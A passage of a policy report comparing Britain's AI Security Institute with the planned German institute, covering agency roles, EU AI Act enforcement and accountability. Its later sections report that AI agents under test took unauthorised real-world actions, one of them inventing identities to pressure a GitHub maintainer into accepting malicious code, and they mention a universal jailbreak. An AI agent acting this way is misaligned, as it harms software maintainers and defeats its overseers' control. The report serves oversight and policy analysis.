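| Basic research | DFKI, CISPA, DLR and universities | Large overlap on privacy and human oversight |
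| Advice to ministers | The BSI on cybersecurity, and each ministry's own experts | Gap in joint assessments of frontier models |
| Frontier evaluation | The AI Office, for EU law | Gap in tests for Germany's national security |

The clearest gap is frontier evaluation. Germany's new law implementing the AI Act does not fill it, because the law only organises supervision and procedures. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, it adds no duties for companies beyond those in the AI Act. Supervisors therefore gain no new national right to demand that a developer submit a frontier model for testing.

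Ministers also lack regular advice that combines cyber, biological and other risks. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) notes that its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, is Germany's representative for the International AI Safety Report, but that report appears once a year and is not about Germany. Bitkom's proposed assessments would be more useful to a minister who had to decide within days whether a new model threatened German hospitals or banks.

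The overlap is largest in basic research. CERTAIN already studies human oversight, according to DFKI. CISPA takes part in ELSA, a European research network whose subjects include technical robustness and privacy protection. Fifteen more institutions joined the network in September 2025 (CISPA, *15 research institutions and universities join "ELSA"*, 2025). If AISI Deutschland set up its own teams on privacy and human oversight, it would compete with these centres for researchers and might well hire some of the people who proposed the institute.

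Cyber defence is another area where duplication could arise. KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026) calls for an institute to prepare Germany for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and it also calls for German and European AI systems that detect, analyse and repel them. An institute could usefully tell the developers of these systems what attackers' models can do, but if it built and ran the systems itself, it would largely duplicate the BSI's work.

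### Security at one agency, safety at another

AISI Deutschland divides its work between the BSI, which handles security, and the BNetzA, which handles safety. The division is clear enough when a criminal steals data from an AI system (security) or a medical AI misses a tumour (safety). In June, dpa gave a simpler example of safety, an AI product that does not suggest a horror film to someone who has asked for a children's film. These examples are very different from the dangers that made Germany want an institute.

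Wählisch describes a harder case from the summer of 2026, in which an AI agent under test at UK AISI tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and develop software. The agent invented identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The testers had deliberately given it internet access but had not authorised these actions, and they were not actively monitoring it at the time. UK AISI's own team discovered and disclosed the incident.

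If the maintainer had been in Germany, the incident would have looked to them like an ordinary cyberattack, which is the BSI's field. But nobody had attacked or misused the AI system, so to the testers it was an unintended error and belonged to the BNetzA. The BSI would know how to examine the code but might not be responsible for finding out why the agent wrote it. That would fall to the BNetzA, whose usual work gives it little experience with malicious code.

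More fundamentally, the division depends on the cause, which nobody knows at the start. An agent that attacks a project may be malfunctioning or following a criminal's instructions, and both agencies would need the same logs from the agent to find out which. If each waited for the other to establish the cause, the code might be in use before anyone warned the project.

A better rule would assign the first steps by urgency. The BSI would warn the victim and help stop the attack, whatever the cause. Specialists from both agencies would then examine a shared set of logs to decide whether the model, its instructions or the test set-up caused the incident. If an AISI Deutschland test had caused it, the institute's two core agencies would be investigating their own staff. Wählisch therefore recommends an independent process for reviewing serious incidents and strict limits on what AI agents can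 reach during tests.

Weapons and manipulation also fit this division badly. A terrorist who asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious is misusing it, which presumably falls to the BSI. If a researcher asks a harmless biological question and the model's answer includes a dangerous design, that is an unintended error and falls to the BNetzA. The same biologist would have to assess both answers, so dividing the teams by field, such as cyber, biology and loss of control, would make better use of scarce experts than dividing them by whether the harm is intended.

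### Signs of duplication

Two bodies can test the same model without duplicating each other's work. The AI Office might test whether a developer has met its legal duties, while AISI Deutschland tests whether the model can break into software that German power companies use. Both tests are worth doing, though the two bodies could share some of the preparation.

Even repeating the same test can be useful. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. If two other institutes had each made 10 attempts under the same conditions and also seen 3 successes, the combined results would have narrowed that range to about 15 to 49 per cent. Repeating a test is wasteful when nobody planned it as a check and a different result would not change anyone's decision.

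Contradictory advice is easier to notice. If the BSI told hospitals they could safely use a model with certain precautions, and a week later AISI Deutschland told them not to use it at all, the hospitals would not know whom to believe. Differing advice would be less worrying if the BSI was advising hospitals about the released version and the institute was advising ministers about a version without safeguards. Each body should therefore state which version it tested and whom its advice is for.

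AISI Deutschland is too new to have a record on either point. Germany could make that record easier to judge by keeping a confidential register of tests, listing for each one the model and version, the question, the body that requested it and the decision it was meant to inform. Officials could then check for similar tests before approving a new one. If two German bodies asked a developer for the same access in the same month, the register should show why both needed it.

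Cooperation with Japan will be an early test of whether AISI Deutschland duplicates existing work. DLR's Institute for AI Safety and Security was already working with Japan's AI Safety Institute before AISI Deutschland existed. In October 2025 its researchers went to Tokyo to agree on the next steps in linking DLR's tools for checking data quality with the Japanese institute's evaluation tools, according to DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025). AISI Deutschland's remit also includes working with foreign partners on common standards. It could join this project and add its knowledge of frontier models, or start separate talks with the same people in Tokyo about much the same tools.

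## Turning findings into action

Testing achieves little if nobody acts on the results, however Germany and Britain divide up the work. Suppose testers find, ten days before a launch, that a new model can break into well-defended company networks and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Neither UK AISI nor AISI Deutschland could order the developer to delay the launch. In Germany, other authorities have legal powers they could use against the developer or its products, but probably not within ten days.

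### From UK AISI to the developer and ministers

UK AISI would first tell the developer what it had found. The developer could then strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch, limit it to selected customers or go ahead regardless. Developers told a House of Commons committee in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers and Law reports that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether its model meets it. If the developer and the institute disagree about how dangerous the model is, the developer's view prevails.

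The institute would also warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, which could advise hospitals and companies to protect themselves before the launch. Ministers could then put pressure on the developer. On 28 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress and the risks, according to 10 Downing Street. He could use such a conversation to ask for a launch to be delayed, but no frontier AI law lets him order a delay.

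British law mostly applies to AI once people are using it. In May, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 let the government apply rules on illegal content to previously unregulated chatbots. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Narayan replied that some of these cases were illegal. It is unclear from the exchange whether xAI ignored a warning from the institute or never received one. Either way, a law against illegal images lets the authorities act after the harm is done, so it would not help them if the institute found a danger ten days before a launch.

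### Britain still has no frontier AI law

The British government once intended to go further. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it agreed AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to give the institute a basis in law, though mainly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. In July 2025, an MP asked about mandatory testing before release, and Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that the government would bring forward AI legislation.

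The government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill by the start of December 2026. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the missing powers, including powers to access models and halt a release. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

Parliament has been considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as health, energy and water. It would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against loss of control over AI, including through the reporting of near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater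 safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, criticised the plans for containing no timetable, no new regulatory power and no duty on developers.

A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would then consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act.

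Commentators disagree about how far the change goes. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The bill might cover a developer because a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much weaker power for the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith wrote in October and Miller after a Commons debate in late November, so the text may have changed in between. Smith's version would give a warning from UK AISI more force, but neither writer describes a power to delay a release. The bill had not become law by 1 December.

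Some peers wanted the bill to do more. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments related to statutory powers for UK AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government resisted. The Commons committee wants a separate AI regulator that could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable. Under this plan, the developer in the example could still disagree with UK AISI but would no longer make the final decision.

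### Who could act in Germany

AISI Deutschland could take the same finding to three authorities. The table shows what each could do, with article numbers from the EU's AI Act.

| Authority | What it can demand | What it can order | Main limit in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | Technical information from makers of IT products | Important facilities, such as power grids, to fix security defects | It cannot forbid the release of an AI model |
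| BNetzA | Information about the AI products it supervises | Correction, withdrawal or recall of products that break the rules (Article 79) | It does not supervise general-purpose models |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Documents (Article 91) and access to the model (Article 92) | Better safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model (Article 93) | It needs time to establish the risk |

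The BSI could act fastest. It can publicly warn about security flaws and examine IT products that are on the market or about to be. In the example, it could tell German companies how to protect themselves, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would. But a warning does not remove the danger, and companies with old systems may need far longer than ten days to follow the advice.

The BNetzA's strongest powers cover finished AI products. When a product endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the AI Act, the agency can give the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it, and can ban it from the German market if the company doesn't comply. These powers would work against a German firm that had built an unsafe hospital assistant on another company's model, but not well against a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model, because under Article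 75 the AI Office supervises such products.

The BNetzA would therefore have to ask the Commission, under Article 88, to use its powers over the model itself. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began to apply. Developers of models that were on the market before those duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can evaluate a model to establish compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability,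 withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 93 these measures are requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access to its model, so the AI Office, unlike UK AISI, does not depend on developers' goodwill.

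In the example, though, ten days would probably be too short. Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, where member states sit. It must also give the developer reasons and a deadline for access, and the developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The powers are also easiest to use once a model is on the EU market or about to reach it. If a developer tests a model in California and has not offered it in Europe, the Commission has little to restrict.

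After the launch, the Commission could still act against a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it could do much less about one whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded. At the beginning of December, it had held these powers for only four months and had not yet restricted a model or fined its developer in any well-known case.

Germany also has to decide how findings reach these authorities. Wählisch asks when AISI Deutschland must involve the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office, and when it should inform the public. The government has not settled these questions. The pooled structure could speed up referrals, since a BNetzA specialist who helped with the test could prepare a request to the Commission the same day. But that prospect might discourage developers from volunteering their models, so Germany needs to tell them in advance which findings it would pass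 on.

### Does an institute need teeth?

Britain's institute has been criticised as weak, and not only because it lacks the power to stop a release. Wählisch argues that an institute may hesitate to criticise a developer forcefully because it needs access to the company's next model. The developer can mention government testing in its model report without revealing what the testers found or whether they considered its response adequate, and the public may then take the test as an endorsement.

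Private testers have a similar difficulty. Rif Saurous of the non-profit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UK AISI is publicly funded, so it wouldn't lose income if it annoyed a company, but it could still lose access.

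Supporters of a voluntary institute reply that compulsion would make companies less cooperative. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that UK AISI become an independent technical body but opposes making it a regulator. The underlying argument, which Fox and Leicht made for Germany, is that companies will more readily trust a tester that cannot punish them.

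Developers have changed their safeguards after voluntary government tests. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute, CAISI, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some of them and retrained its monitoring systems in response to others.

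Anthropic reported a bigger change the same month. The government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address that whole type of attack instead of blocking the one example.

These cases are evidence against critics' claim that a voluntary institute changes nothing, but they are weaker evidence that one could delay a dangerous launch like the one in the example. The companies reported the changes themselves, and the fixes were in their own interest, since no company wants to sell an agent that attackers can take over. ChatGPT Agent was also already on sale when CAISI found the flaws. There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying a profitable model for months because government testers asked it to.

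The cases also do not show that compulsion would have made the companies less cooperative. Neither institute could punish OpenAI or Anthropic, so we don't know whether the companies would have given less access to one that could. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The difference suggests that AI regulation may discourage releases. But Britain's figure was 7 per cent without a frontier AI law, and companies might delay a European launch because of data protection or other rules. The figures also cover releases to customers, not access for testers.

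A separate regulator would reduce the conflict, but developers would know that UK AISI's evidence might reach the regulator. A law could make them hand over a model, but it could hardly make their engineers volunteer an unfinished safeguard or quickly explain a strange result. UK AISI would probably get access to more models, but developers would help less with each one.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has published recommendations that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system as a last resort, if its developer refused to contain it. The expert panel that wrote them also suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies, so that auditors would have less reason to please the companies they test. Britain could adopt a similar last resort, allowing a regulator to delay a release only when a developer would not deal with a serious finding. This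 would probably discourage cooperation less than a general power to fine developers for whatever UK AISI found. But California is home to some of the largest developers, whereas Britain would mostly have to rely on controlling sales to British customers.

### UK AISI's own incident

UK AISI also needs somebody to check its work, as its tests in July 2026 showed. It gave advanced AI agents internet access and a cybersecurity challenge, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent pressed a GitHub maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

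Agents acted without authorisation in about 8 per cent of the runs. The testers had removed protections to see what the models could do, so products on sale should not be expected to show the same rate. The figure is a better measure of how dangerous such testing is, and it was high enough that someone should have been monitoring the runs.

UK AISI stopped all relevant activity, investigated the incident and reported it on 4 August. According to Narayan, it then began to tighten limits on internet access, monitor evaluations in real time and isolate agents more securely, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. He was explaining that the risk was manageable, but the remark is also a criticism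 of UK AISI, which had not been monitoring its agents.

The institute deserves credit for being open about its failure. But that openness depended on the people who had made the mistake, and an institute that feared for its reputation might have kept quiet. An outside reviewer with access to the logs could check that the report was complete and, some months later, that the new controls worked. Reports would also be easier to compare if every institute and developer recorded the same facts. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how the testers contained the agent and what harm followed.

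Parliament has been slower to get answers from UK AISI. In his letter of 7 September, Byrne complained about the long wait for a meeting, which he said his committee needed for an inquiry on AI and the workforce. He asked for a reply by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan. UK AISI finally appeared on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Earlier that day, the MPs heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of four developers.

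The delay came during the summer break and a reorganisation of government, so it need not mean that UK AISI was avoiding scrutiny. The reorganisation also blurred responsibility for overseeing it. Byrne's committee formally examines the business department, but UK AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had also written to Narayan, three days before Byrne's letter, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting rules applied to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Parliament could agree on one committee to lead and have UK AISI appear before it at least once a year, with private sessions for secret findings.

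### Measuring influence

An institute can publish many evaluations without changing anything. Wählisch would ask whether a finding led a company to alter its model, helped an authority prevent an incident or improved the defences of critical infrastructure. He would also count testing tools that others adopted. This criterion favours UK AISI because anyone can use its Inspect software.

UK AISI could publish each year how many serious weaknesses in safeguards it had reported, and how many the developers had fixed before release, after release or not at all. It would not have to name the companies. It should retest the safeguards after each fix, because a developer may block the testers' exact method but leave a slight variation open. Parliament could also use the number of unfixed weaknesses to see how often it mattered that UK AISI had no power to delay a release.

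It is hard to tell who deserves credit for patched systems, even when they are easy to count. In October Narayan announced that two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software belonging to 18 departments. Experts at the Government Cyber Unit did the work, and it is a substantial result for the unit. UK AISI could claim some of the credit only if its findings had helped those experts choose which models and methods to use or which systems to examine.

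Tracing an institute's influence on government decisions is harder still. UK AISI's letter to Burnham preceded his announcement of a Cabinet committee on AI, and he quoted the institute's assessment to MPs. But commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* also credit the cyber-attack on the work and pensions ministry. To separate such causes in future, officials could record their plans before they see a test result and compare them with what they then do. If the energy ministry planned to connect a new model to its systems in March and postponed this after reading UK AISI's findings, the institute would have good evidence of influence, even if the reason stayed secret for several years.
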